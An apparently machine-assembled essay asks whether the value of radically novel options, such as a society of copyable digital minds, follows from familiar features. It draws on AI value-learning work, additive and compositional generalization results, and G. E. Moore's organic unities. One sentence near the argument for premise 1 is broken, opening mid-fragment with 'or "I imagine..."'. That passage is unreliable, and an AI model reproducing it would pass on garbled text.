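# Whether radically novel options decompose into familiar value-relevant features

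## The question, and the argument that new options are made of familiar parts

The decomposition claim holds that the value of an unprecedented option follows from its familiar features and a known rule for combining them. An option is an outcome or course of action that someone could bring about and that people can judge better or worse. A value-relevant feature is any property that affects how good or bad an option is, such as suffering, friendship or fairness. If the claim is true, people can judge a future unlike anything in history mostly by breaking it into features and using the judgments they have already made about those features. Otherwise, someone could know the value of every feature and still be wrong about the whole.

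Philosophers argued about the value of parts and wholes long before computers existed. The question is now pressing because developers train AI systems on human judgments and want the results to hold up in cases nobody judged. People may supply these judgments as feedback, as when a rater marks one answer as better than another, or a learning algorithm may infer what people want from what they do. Either way, the number of judged cases is finite. When the AI company Anthropic published a new "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026, a spokesperson told reporters that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles" to use good judgment in novel situations (Fortune, 2026).

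The more capable the system, the wider the gap between the cases people have judged and those they haven't. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, pointed out that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people across the board, would be useful largely because it could find plans its programmers never imagined. Much simpler programs already do this. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, given the task of producing an oscillating circuit, turned the tracks on its own circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. *Beyond the human training distribution* imagines an AI chief executive that reorients its company towards semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue and sold as companions. People have opinions about toys, pets, assistants and tissue research, but nobody has a settled opinion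 about a product that combines them in this way. Such cases may arrive quickly, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives better than even odds that, once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will happen within a decade.

### The value generalization problem

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the difficulty the value generalization problem and states it formally. Let *V* be everything a person values, written as pairs of an outcome and a number for how the person would judge that outcome on encountering it. Through behaviour the person can communicate only a subset of these pairs, *S*. An AI system forms its own estimate, *V′*, which could agree with *V* on every outcome in *S* and still be wrong about the rest. Statistics can help where precedents exist, and Spotify predicts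 fairly well whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band, but an outcome with no earlier instances provides no data to correlate.

De Font-Reaulx is optimistic all the same. Most people have never had occasion to run from a scorpion in their bedroom, yet anyone can predict that a stranger would not want one there, because the scorpion threatens health and bodily integrity, which the stranger surely values. Many values are instrumental in this way, and an observer can derive them from more basic ones. In symbols, the value of an outcome *o* is

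V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where *r(o)* is the intrinsic value of *o*, its value apart from anything it leads to, and each impact term is the difference *o* makes to the expected value of some further outcome *xᵢ*. Suppose a woman rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for her, so its value is the change from −20 to −5, which is 15. No one had to observe her attitude to vaccines.

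The same reasoning covers unprecedented catastrophes, since a catastrophe destroys things people already care about. But it only covers a new outcome's effects on other outcomes. The formula takes the outcome's intrinsic value, *r(o)*, as given, and for some new options this term accounts for most of the value. The decomposition claim is more ambitious because it requires that intrinsic value also be recoverable from familiar features.

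### A society of digital minds

A society could consist of minds that run as software and that their makers can copy, pause, merge and edit. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe many of the ways such a society would differ from ours. Given spare hardware, minds can be copied exactly, quickly and cheaply. An operator who deletes one can immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition, so economic pressure could make deletion routine. Thousands of subjective years might fit into one calendar year. Designers could choose what the minds want, even a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that two runs of one program contain twice as much experience as one run, and that closely related copies might hold rights and responsibilities collectively.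 They also suggest that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. If two copies separate for a year and then merge into a single mind with both sets of memories, it is unclear whether anybody has died. Even counting the members would be contentious because, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes, the same hardware and software may serve many roles, which makes it hard to say where one moral patient (a being whose interests matter for its own sake) stops and another begins.

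Does judging this society require interpolation or extrapolation? Interpolation means judging a case that lies among those already judged, and extrapolation means judging one that lies outside them. Machine learning has a geometrical version of this distinction, in which each case is a point with one coordinate per feature. The convex hull of the judged cases is the set of all their weighted averages, and a new case calls for interpolation if it lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses this definition, as does *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021), which shows that new cases rarely fall inside the hull when there are many features. If cases are spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a new one will probably fall inside the hull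 only if there are more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d old cases, or about eleven trillion for 100 features. Balestriero and colleagues also examined 30 dimensions of a trained image network's internal representation and found that only about 1% of ImageNet test images lay inside the hull of about a million training images, even though such networks recognise images well.

By that standard the digital society lies outside the judged cases, but so does nearly every ordinary situation with enough detail. Distance from precedent alone is therefore a poor reason to expect judgment to fail. A person who knows what each feature is worth and how features combine can work out the value of a case far beyond the hull, and the argument for decomposition is that people do know these things.

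### The argument in three premises

1. People can describe every option completely, for purposes of value, in terms of features that humans have met.
2. Human judgments fix what each of those features contributes.
3. The rule for combining features is known from familiar combinations, and it still holds in new ones.

Therefore verdicts on unprecedented options follow from verdicts already given.

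The reasoning is valid. An option can be written as a list of features *f₁, …, fₙ*. If *cᵢ(fᵢ)* is what each feature contributes and *R* is the rule for combining contributions, the option's value is *R(c₁(f₁), …, cₙ(fₙ))*. Premise 1 guarantees that the list includes everything that matters, premise 2 supplies the contributions and premise 3 supplies *R*. The rule need not be a plain sum. Friendship might count for less in a life of constant pain, for example, so the value of the two features together would differ from the sum of their separate contributions. The argument allows any such interaction, provided that people have learned it from familiar cases and that it carries over to the new option.

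Much of the argument's appeal comes from applying it to cases. Deleting a digital mind while a copy made that morning lives on ends a stream of experience, loses a day of memories, perhaps breaks off a project, and may frighten the mind beforehand or grieve its friends. People already know all of these from deaths, amnesia after accidents, and abandoned work. Shulman and Bostrom apply the same reasoning to friendship, one of the hardest cases. They write that friendship is a complex good, but that perhaps someone could reduce it to loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, then reassemble those constituents so that digital minds sustain more and deeper friendships than humans can. Their "perhaps" matters because a list of constituents supports the argument only if nothing valuable is lost when the good is broken down and reassembled.

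A more general consideration also favours premise 1. People have to describe an option using concepts they already have, so any option they can discuss comes to them in familiar terms.

or "I imagine..." is how such descriptions tend to begin, and everyday words follow. That shows that people can describe the option. It does not show that the description is complete for purposes of value, since a true account of a piece of music in terms of pitch and duration can leave a reader with no idea whether the piece is any good.

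Some AI safety proposals rest on a similar step from parts to wholes. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) sketches a system that breaks a task too complex for people to supervise into subtasks that people can still guide. The plan depends on "part-to-complete generalization", meaning that if the solutions to the subtasks accord with human values, the complete solution will too. The parts here are pieces of work rather than features of outcomes, but as in the decomposition argument, a conclusion about the whole is inferred from its parts. Mai and colleagues present this step as a hypothesis that researchers still need to measure.

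### Value and judgments of value

The argument can be read as a claim about value, that how good the digital society would be depends on its familiar features and the rule. Premise 2 then requires human judgments to be good evidence of what each feature is really worth. The argument can also be read as a claim about human judgments, that an observer could predict what people would say about the society from what they say about its parts. On this reading, Premise 2 requires only that those judgments be consistent enough for prediction.

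Suppose that all that matters in the digital society is its members' total happiness. Every evening an operator deletes ten thousand contented copies, painlessly and without warning, and every morning starts ten thousand equally contented new ones. The value of this arrangement decomposes perfectly. Yet a panel whose separate ratings of a contented day, a painless end and a new life add up to approval might still recoil from the whole arrangement because it sounds like a massacre. Now suppose instead that the nightly replacement is a grave evil that can't be measured by counting happy days, but the panel judges only by that count. An observer could predict the panel's verdict exactly even though it would be wrong.

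De Font-Reaulx writes about judgment and takes values to be psychological facts. This leaves open what an AI should do for a smoker who values smoking only because of a false belief that it is harmless. Some toy evidence suggests that learned preferences can extend in an orderly way to unfamiliar objects. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then gave them mazes containing two objects in pairings they had not trained on. A single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Averaging the scores by feature showed that shape usually counted for more than colour.

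This is weaker support than it may seem. The held-back items were pairs of objects, and the same objects appeared in other pairs used to fit the scores. The 90% figure therefore measures how coherent the preferences were, not how well a new object's worth follows from the worth of its colour and shape. Brown and Young also found that a feature's value depended on the agents' training history, including which other features it had appeared with. When a second goal shared a feature with the first, the agents came to value the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

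### The opposing view

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligence would probably have options that humans "could not have dreamed of" and that fit human concepts awkwardly at best. Since no human can give an example of such an option, Conitzer uses an analogy in which humans serve ants and try to do what the ants would want by the ants' own concepts. In one episode, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light so they can watch other colonies develop at an accelerated pace. It is doubtful that the Council has any fact to discover here, because ants who could understand the offer would no longer be much like ants. The Council could instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but this would express the Council's view of what is good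 for ants. On this view, translating a radically new option into familiar features replaces the judgment the case requires with a different one that people are able to make.

The strength of the analogy depends on whether humans are as limited, relative to a superintelligence, as ants are relative to humans. Unlike ants, people have language and can build up descriptions of things they have never seen. Conitzer considers the reply that humans, perhaps with help from AI, could learn to understand anything significant, but sees no basis for confidence in it. Conitzer thinks some evidence points the other way, such as the fact that people still have little intuitive grasp of quantum physics after a century.

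Conitzer's doubt is about premise 1, that familiar descriptions are complete. So is the suspicion that a new whole might have a kind of value no familiar thing has. Soares raises a more mundane version of the doubt, that a set of examples covering every relevant dimension people can think of may still miss some. Features can also become hard to identify when the picture of the world changes. Soares imagines a system trained to produce diamond, which it identifies by counting carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The system then adopts a physics of protons, neutrons and electrons, and can no longer find any carbon atoms in its model. "Death" and "person" may become similarly hard to identify once minds branch and merge.

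Other doubts concern what each feature contributes (premise 2). Shulman and Bostrom speculate about levels of bliss that no human brain could produce. Pleasure is a familiar feature, but nobody has judged it at that intensity, and human judgments about ordinary pleasures, such as a good meal, do not obviously settle whether its value keeps rising in proportion to its intensity. G. E. Moore used the term "organic unities" for wholes whose intrinsic value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Anyone who believes in them will reject the rule of combination (premise 3), at least where that difference first appears in a combination nobody has encountered.

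In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith challenges assumptions about both what features contribute to value and how those contributions combine. He argues that intuitions work like training data for a limited range of cases. Beyond that range, there may be no single correct way to extend a concept, even though people care how someone extends it. He adds that the features that make something an edge case often make it matter less, as with a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation that may or may not count as alive. This is less true of the digital society, because the copying that makes its members hard to count as persons could also make them outnumber every human who has ever lived.

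## When the values of seen combinations fix the values of unseen ones

The simplest rule for combining features is addition. A value function is additive when it has the form

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where *xᵢ* is the level of feature *i* and *fᵢ* depends on that level alone. The individual functions can have any shape. A tenth friend may add less than the first, for instance, as long as the amount does not depend on how healthy or free the person is.

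Take two features that a society of digital minds might have: members may copy themselves, and every member gets a vote. Suppose people judge a society with neither feature at 0, one with copying alone at 3 and one with votes alone at 4. An additive rule then leaves no choice about the society with both:

V(both) = V(copying) + V(votes) − V(neither) = 3 + 4 − 0 = 7

But perhaps the true value is −5, because anyone who can copy themselves can also create a majority. The interaction, which is the combination's true value minus the sum of 7, is then −5 − 7 = −12.

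A defender of addition could include "elections go to whoever makes the most copies" as a third feature with a contribution of −12, and the sum would be correct again. The repair is legitimate in this example because rigged elections are familiar, and people could have worked out the −12 in advance from their views on rigged elections, much as de Font-Reaulx derives the value of a vaccine from the value of avoiding flu. The repair is empty when the only way to learn the extra feature's contribution is to judge the whole combination.

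### Which combinations the judged cases settle

On a graph, the three judged societies are the corners of a triangle, at (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The society with both features is at (1,1), outside the triangle, so judging it counts as extrapolation. In *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, Ord (2024) distinguishes two kinds of generalisation beyond the convex hull of the judged points, which here is the triangle. He uses "extrapolation" for points outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull, and "hyperpolation" for points outside both. The affine hull contains every weighted sum of the judged points whose weights add up to 1, even if some weights are negative.

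The point (1,1) equals (1,0) plus (0,1) minus (0,0), so it lies in the affine hull of those three points. Applying the same weights (1, 1 and −1) to their values gives the prediction of 7. In this sense, additivity turns extrapolation into something close to interpolation. The combination is new, but people have already judged each feature at its current level, and the old values determine the new one.

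With more levels per feature, a lot depends on coverage, meaning which features and combinations people have judged. Suppose people have given harm scores to six pairings of a thing and something that happens to it. The table shows those scores in plain type and puts asterisks around the scores inferred by addition.

| | Day of pain | Early death | Duplication | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 50 | ? | ? |
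| Dog | 4 | \*44\* | ? | ? |
| Spreadsheet | ? | ? | 1 | 3 |
| Address book | ? | ? | 2 | \*4\* |

We can draw each judged pair as a link between its row label, on the left of a page, and its column label, on the right. If values are additive, the judged pairs fix the value of an unseen pair only if a chain of links joins its two labels. For example, dog is linked to early death through pain and human, so adding and subtracting alternately along the chain gives a score of 4 − 10 + 50 = 44.

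No chain joins human to duplication, so the judged scores don't determine the score for duplicating a human. Adding 100 to the contributions of "human" and "dog" and subtracting 100 from those of "day of pain" and "early death" leaves all six judged scores the same but raises the score for duplicating a human by 100. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) prove the general result for additive models with two features. The observed pairs determine an unseen pair's score exactly when its two levels are in the same connected group.

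Premise 2, that human judgments fix what each feature contributes, can fail even when people have met every feature. Every row and column in the table is familiar and the rule is stipulated, yet the value of duplicating a human is undetermined. People have judged many things that happen to humans or to files, but few that happen to both.

If people can give a single reliable score for duplicating a human, that score would connect the two groups and determine the rest of the table. Someone who says that deleting a program is a kind of death is proposing such a link, which may be why the comparison seems so important.

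In general, the values of 2*d* − 1 well-chosen pairs fix the values of all the pairs in a grid of *d* by *d* levels, so this table needs seven. Twenty features with ten levels each give 10²⁰ combinations, but a bound derived by Mahajan and colleagues implies that the values of about 4,700 randomly drawn combinations would fix the values of all of them with a probability of at least 90%. The cases people have judged in the past are not a random sample, however, and include thousands of closely related cases but none of other kinds.

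The same paper tests a version of the idea on photographs of birds, where the features are the kind of bird (waterbird or landbird) and the background (water or land). When the researchers removed one of the four combinations from the training data, an ordinary classifier was right 43% of the time on its worst combination, averaged across the four possible removals. A classifier built on additive structure reached 78.7%, compared with 86% when it was trained on all four combinations. The additive terms here describe how images arise, so the experiment is evidence that the mathematics can work on messy data, but it doesn't show that values add.

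### Knowing the rule

The score of 44 for a dog's early death also assumes that the effects of the kind of being and the kind of harm add, which the judged cases do not support over multiplying. The effects may instead multiply, so that every harm to a dog is the same fraction as bad as that harm to a human. A day of pain is 0.4 times as bad for the dog as for the human, so early death would score 0.4 × 50 = 20. Both rules fit the three judged scores perfectly, and only a judgment about the fourth case, the dog's early death, could distinguish between them.

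If people know that values multiply, they can extend that rule to unseen combinations as easily as they can extend addition. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, note that their results cover any known, reversible transformation of a sum, and taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Some interactions cannot be turned into sums by any such transformation. In the voting example, copying improves a society without votes (from 0 to 3) and ruins a society with them (from 4 to −5). No rescaling that keeps better options above worse ones can make those two changes equal, as addition requires.

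The result named in that paper's title generalizes the two-by-two calculation. The Cartesian product of several sets contains every way of picking one member from each, so here it contains every combination of levels that have appeared somewhere, whether or not they have appeared together. Lachapelle and colleagues study decoders, networks that turn a short description of a scene into an image. They prove that, under some technical conditions, if the true decoder and the learned one are both additive and agree on the training images, they also agree on the whole Cartesian product. One condition is that the training cases form a single connected region, a requirement loosely similar to the chains of links.

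They tested this on pictures of two balls at different heights, leaving out every picture in which both balls were in the upper half. An additive network could still produce images with both balls high, but a comparable network without the additive structure could not. Addition fails when one ball passes in front of the other, because what the hidden ball adds to the picture then depends on where the other ball is. In the dataset where the balls could also move sideways, the researchers removed the images where this happened.

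Lachapelle and colleagues also warn that the Cartesian product may contain unreasonable combinations. For example, a list of features of lives might include "no lasting memories" and "a lifelong friendship". An additive rule will give the pair a value even if no possible life has both features.

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove a related guarantee for sums of arbitrary functions, each taking one feature or a small group of features. The combinations can differ greatly between old and new cases, provided that each feature or group on its own stays about as common as before. The features' covariance must also be well-conditioned, which means that no feature can be almost predictable from the others. Features that have always occurred together violate this condition, because past cases can't be used to separate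 their contributions.

Even a correct rule helps little if the person applying it misreads the case. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) trained networks with an encoder that extracts a description of each object from an image and a decoder that draws the image from those descriptions. Once an additive decoder had learned to draw each object, it drew unseen combinations correctly, but the encoder could still misdescribe the objects in images of those combinations. To correct this, the researchers had the decoder draw new combinations and trained the encoder to recover the descriptions used to draw them. Similarly, members of a panel judging digital minds might know exactly how bad loneliness is but fail to recognise it in a mind that merges with its copies every evening.

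None of these results applies to a feature that has stayed at one level in every case so far. If nobody has ever judged a being that can be in two places at once, there is no link to that level, and judging such a being is hyperpolation in Ord's sense. Ord argues that useful guesses are still possible. For example, a lamp near a wall casts a patch of light bounded by a hyperbola, and someone who sees only the wall can infer the cone of light that fills the room, because the cone is simpler than the hyperbola.

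A theory of value might similarly explain judgments about ordinary people as a special case of something simpler. But Ord grants that infinitely many extensions fit any slice and that none is canonical. He also thinks that, unless the whole is simpler than the slice, the best available guess may be that the new dimension makes no difference. For a being in two places at once, that guess would ignore its double location, which is the only thing that made the case hard.

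### The full expansion

Premise 3 also allows for interactions that people have learned from familiar cases, and there is a standard way to write them down. For yes-or-no features, begin with the value of an option that has none of them. Add a term for each feature the option has, then a correction for each pair, another for each triple, and so on:

V(S) = Σ m(T), summed over every subset T of S

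Here *S* is the option's set of features, and *m(T)* is what remains of *V(T)* after subtracting the terms for all smaller subsets of *T*. In the voting example, the terms are 0 for neither feature, 3 for copying, 4 for votes and −12 for the pair, and they add up to −5.

This works for every possible value function, including one that assigns values at random. The claim that an option's value comes from its features and their combinations is therefore always true, and doesn't help us value a new option. It becomes informative only if we also assume that the terms for larger combinations are zero, or that people have already encountered the combinations those terms belong to.

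The number of terms shows how much that addition is worth. For twenty features:

| Terms allowed | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| Single features only | 21 |
| Single features and pairs | 211 |
| Single features, pairs and triples | 1,351 |
| All combinations | 1,048,576 |

Each number includes one term for the option with no features, and equals the number of well-chosen judgments needed to determine the function. In the full expansion, the term for all twenty features together affects only the option that has them all, so that option could still have any value even if a person judged the other 1,048,575 perfectly. If features interact only in pairs, 211 judgments are enough to determine the value of every option. For forty features, it takes 821 judgments if only pairs interact and about 1.1 trillion in the full expansion.

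Given these counts, a convincing example of an interaction between two familiar features refutes addition but is only weak evidence against decomposition, because people can learn the correction and reuse it. Interactions among features that have never occurred together are the more serious problem for decomposition. A digital society might combine exact copying, a thousandfold change in the speed of experience, merging and designed preferences. People have thoughts about each of these, but almost none of the pairs, let alone the triples, has occurred in any being they have had to judge.

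### What a learning system assumes about a new pair

A learning system gives some answer for a new pair even when the judged cases do not determine one. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) derives this answer for kernel models, which use learned weights to predict a new case from its similarity to each training case. Kernel models are simple enough to analyse exactly, and under some conditions they closely approximate neural networks. The analysis assumes that the inputs are "compositionally structured", meaning that the similarity of two cases depends only on how many components they share. For example, a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

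They prove that the output of any such model is a sum of values, one for each component and each combination of components that appeared in training. They call this conjunction-wise additivity. For a training case with components *a* and *b*, the output is

f(a, b) = f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

and the last term lets the model fit any training data at all, interactions included. For a pair that never appeared in training, the last term is missing. The reason is easy to see. A new pair shares *a* with some training cases and *b* with others, but it shares both with none. The prediction is therefore a constant, plus something from the cases containing *a*, plus something from the cases containing *b*.

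So for a wholly new pair, the model predicts a plain sum, even if every pair in its training data had a large interaction. In the voting example, it would predict about 7. This default comes from how the model measures similarity and is not evidence that the new features don't interact. Reward models that score attributes separately and add the scores have the same default by design.

With three or more components, the model can do better because a new case may contain pairs it has seen. Suppose that whether a being can feel determines whether its comfort or its usefulness matters. A model that has seen feeling paired with comfort and feeling paired with usefulness can in principle handle new combinations of all three. However, these models cannot generalize to new pairs when the task is to infer that A and C belong together because A and B do and B and C do. The question of which minds count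 as the same person in a society of copies has this structure.

Lippl and Stachenfeld also found two ways in which the models go wrong on tasks that they could in principle solve. In a "memorization leak", a model trained on plain sums gives part of the credit to the specific pairs it has seen. That part is missing when a new pair comes along, so the prediction shrinks towards zero. In one family of addition tasks whose values average zero, the model multiplies the right answer by

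m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

where *p* is the number of levels that training has paired with every level of the other component. *S* measures how strongly the model's internal representation encodes single components, and reaches its maximum of one half when it does not encode pairs at all. With *p* = 1 and *S* = 0.4 the factor is two thirds, so a new combination worth −9 gets a score of −6. With *p* = 4 it is about 0.89. A system that judged options this way would rank new combinations correctly among themselves, but would make an unprecedented disaster look milder than a familiar one that was equally bad.

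The other failure is "shortcut bias". The researchers gave the models a task in which a context determines which of two features decides the answer. In the hardest version, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Many models relied on that correlation, memorised the remaining cases and got every new combination wrong. When the training data left out fewer combinations, the correlation was weaker and a much wider range of models learned the real rule.

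To test whether larger networks behave the same way, Lippl and Stachenfeld trained three common kinds of image network on pairs of pictures, some of handwritten digits and some of everyday objects. A sum over the combinations seen in training predicted the networks' responses well. Their answers to new addition problems were compressed, as the formula implies, and larger training sets reduced the compression, with one exception to the predicted pattern. On the context task, the networks did better than chance in the two easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest.

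The theory gives no numerical bounds for deep networks, and the experiments did not include large language models. Lippl and Stachenfeld expect that other learning mechanisms could escape these limits. Any that did would still need a source of information about how the members of a new pair interact.

### Recovering an interaction from one feature at a time

In August 2026, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, showed that under certain assumptions the missing interaction can come from the scatter in the data. In their setting, each training case has only one feature switched on, as when a laboratory tests drugs singly and wants to know what they do together. Ordinarily such data contain nothing about interactions. Their model is

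Y = Σ fⱼ(Xⱼ) + Σ gₖ(βₖ·X + hₖ(ε))

The first sum is additive. In the second, each *gₖ* is a curve applied to a weighted total of several features, which lets the features interact. The random variation between one measurement and the next, *ε*, enters inside the curve, whereas most statistical models add it at the end.

The voting example shows what this buys. Let *x₁* be how freely members may copy themselves and *x₂* how much voting power each one has, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *ε* be the leniency of the person giving the rating, with a median of 0, and suppose that ratings follow this formula:

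rating = 1 + 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 4^x₁ · 5^x₂ · e^(−ε)

The median rating is 0 with neither feature, 3 with full copying, 4 with full votes and −5 with both, as before. Suppose a researcher sees only the surveys in which at most one feature is present. Ratings are four times as spread out with copying as with neither feature, and five times as spread out with votes. In this model, the term that spreads the ratings also makes the features interact. The researcher can therefore infer that this term will be 4 × 5 = 20 times its original size with both features, which gives a median of 1 + 6 + 8 − 20 = −5, rather than the 7 obtained by adding the medians for copying and votes.

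This requires two assumptions. First, the noise must enter inside the curve, so that a harsh or lenient rater moves along the same curve that a second feature would move along. Disagreement among raters can then substitute for the combination that nobody has tested. If the noise is simply added to the finished rating, the spread of ratings doesn't provide this information. Second, the interaction part must be strictly increasing in the noise, *ε*. A rating at the thirtieth percentile then corresponds to the same *ε* in every survey, so the researcher can match ratings across surveys.

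The proof of the main theorem also requires that the interaction curves be built from exponentials and polynomials without being plain polynomials. If there are several interactions, the noise must enter them at different rates of growth. Under all these conditions, Šola and colleagues prove that data on single features determine the outcome for every combination of levels within the observed ranges. Beyond those ranges, the interaction part is still known up to a constant, but the separate contributions are unknown. The method would therefore not help with a pleasure more intense than any that people have judged.

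The method's practical results are mixed but good enough to take seriously. In a screen of 38 cancer drugs, it learned from 11,856 single-drug measurements and predicted 358,560 measurements of combinations. Its mean squared error was 1.05, against 1.68 for a purely additive network and 2.52 for an ordinary one. But the single-drug responses were scaled to have a variance of 1, so a typical error was about as large as their standard deviation. In another screen, with 101 drugs, the additive network had the lower error, 0.73 against 0.82. The method also did best on seven of eight tasks of predicting how combinations of settings affect a machine-learning program, and on the eighth it did worse than a simple linear model. The neural networks that implement the method do not enforce all of the theorem's assumptions.

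Judgments of value would satisfy monotonicity only if raters differed along something like a single scale of leniency, with the more lenient of any two giving the higher score to every society. Real disagreements about value seldom follow a single scale. One person may be lenient about copying and strict about votes, and another the reverse, and a single *ε* cannot represent both. A researcher could check this by asking the same people about each feature separately and seeing whether their order from strictest to most lenient stays the same. Repeated ratings by one person might come closer to the assumption, if that person's mood shifted all the ratings in the same direction.

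The assumption about where the noise enters is harder to check, because surveys about single features don't show why people disagree. Ratings of a copying society might be widely spread because raters find one difficult to imagine, which seems especially likely for options that no one has experienced. A panel of puzzled raters could produce the same medians and spreads in single-feature surveys as the panel in the example. But its median rating for the society with both features could be 7, −5 or anything else, and the only way to find out would be to ask the panel to rate that society.

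## Moore's organic unities: wholes worth more or less than their parts

The interaction in the voting example came from invented numbers, but the philosopher G. E. Moore believed that real values interact too, and that many of the best and worst things people know of owe their value to this interaction. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he warns against assuming that a whole's value equals the sum of its parts' values, because a whole can have a value that "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". Moore calls such wholes organic, and he means only this by the word. The parts need not sustain one another as the organs of a body do, and a part does not become a different thing by belonging to the whole.

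### Beauty, cruelty and punishment

Moore's first example is being conscious of a beautiful object. He thinks a beautiful object that nobody perceives has little value, and perhaps none. Consciousness by itself doesn't add much value, because people are also conscious when they look at a doorknob, and looking at a doorknob is worth next to nothing. Yet being conscious of a beautiful object is worth a great deal, so most of its value must come from the combination of the object and the consciousness.

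In *The Ideal*, the book's sixth chapter, Moore adds emotion as a part. He asks how valuable the feeling aroused by Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would be in someone unaware of the music. He also imagines a man who hears every note but notices none of the melodies or harmonies. Neither state seems to have much of the value of appreciating the symphony. The same kind of feeling directed at something ugly can make the whole state bad.

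Moore reaches these verdicts by his method of isolation. To find out whether something is good in itself, a person imagines that it exists entirely alone and asks whether its existence would still be good. This excludes the thing's consequences. The method fits Moore's view that intrinsic value depends only on a thing's intrinsic properties, the ones it has apart from its relations to anything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he did not state this view explicitly until 1922, but it already guided the earlier book. If the view is right, a thing has the same intrinsic value in every context, so it can be judged alone.

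Pleasure in another person's pain is a harder case. Heathwood points out in *Organic Unities* (2013) that if pleasure is good, pain is bad and the two simply add, then once somebody is suffering, it would be better for an onlooker to enjoy it. Moore thought the enjoyment made things worse. In *The Ideal*, he imagines a universe containing only minds absorbed in cruelty and concludes that it would be far worse than no universe at all. People who agree may really be condemning the victim's pain, but Moore replies that more delight makes the situation worse even when the amount of pain is held fixed, and that cruelty seems just as odious when the victim is imaginary.

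Punishment combines two bad things, a crime and the criminal's suffering. Moore argues in *The Ideal* that inflicting pain on someone whose state of mind is bad can improve matters on the whole if the pain is not too intense, though he does not claim that the result is good. To explain how a second evil can help, he distinguishes between the value something has "as a whole", which comes only from the combination, and its value "on the whole", which also includes the values of the parts. The combination of crime and punishment can have positive value as a whole and still be bad on the whole.

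Sven Danielsson's version of the case doesn't assume that a criminal's suffering can make things better, an idea many people reject. If Alf is going to be punished, it is less bad that he committed the crime than that Beth committed an equally serious one. Even someone who thinks punishment never improves anything can agree that punishing the innocent is worse than punishing the guilty.

### Where the extra value belongs

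Thomas Hurka distinguishes two readings of Moore's principle. On the holistic reading, which was Moore's own, each part keeps its value inside the whole, and the combination adds or subtracts value. On the conditional reading, which Christine Korsgaard defends, the parts themselves change value when they enter the whole, so the combination need not add or subtract any. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, also holds that intrinsic value varies with context, and argues for this from a link between values and reasons.

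Suppose that an unpunished crime has a value of −20, the same suffering without any crime has a value of −10, and the crime followed by the punishment has a value of −15. Several sets of accounts lead to that total:

| Account of the punished crime | Crime | Suffering | Combination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | −20 | −10 | +15 | −15 |
| Conditional, suffering changes | −20 | +5 | 0 | −15 |
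| Conditional, crime changes | −5 | −10 | 0 | −15 |

Hurka shows that the two readings can always yield the same overall value for a state of affairs, so we cannot tell which is right from people's verdicts on whole cases alone. On either reading, crimes and suffering have to be judged together, because both accounts include a change of 15 that nobody could have found by judging them separately.

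The readings do differ on the suffering itself. On Moore's reading it is still bad, and a judge has reason to regret it even while imposing a just sentence. As *Retribution and organic unities* (2006) notes, Moore's principle in *Principia Ethica* therefore excludes one kind of retributivism, the view that punishing a guilty person is an intrinsic good. The conditional reading allows that view, as the +5 in the table shows.

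They also disagree about the method of isolation. If a thing's value depends on its surroundings, we may learn little about its value elsewhere by judging it alone. Mark Schroeder makes this point in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value*. He also raises a difficulty for the conditional reading. When someone enjoys another's pain, it is unclear why the pleasure should become bad because of the pain, rather than the pain become worse because someone enjoys it. Moore doesn't have to choose, since he assigns the difference in value to the whole.

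Campbell Brown (2007), in *Two kinds of holism about values*, defends Moore partly on grounds of simplicity. If parts have fixed values that always add up to the value of the whole, atomism follows, which Brown considers absurd. He would give up addition rather than fixed values, because letting the value of each part vary introduces unnecessary values.

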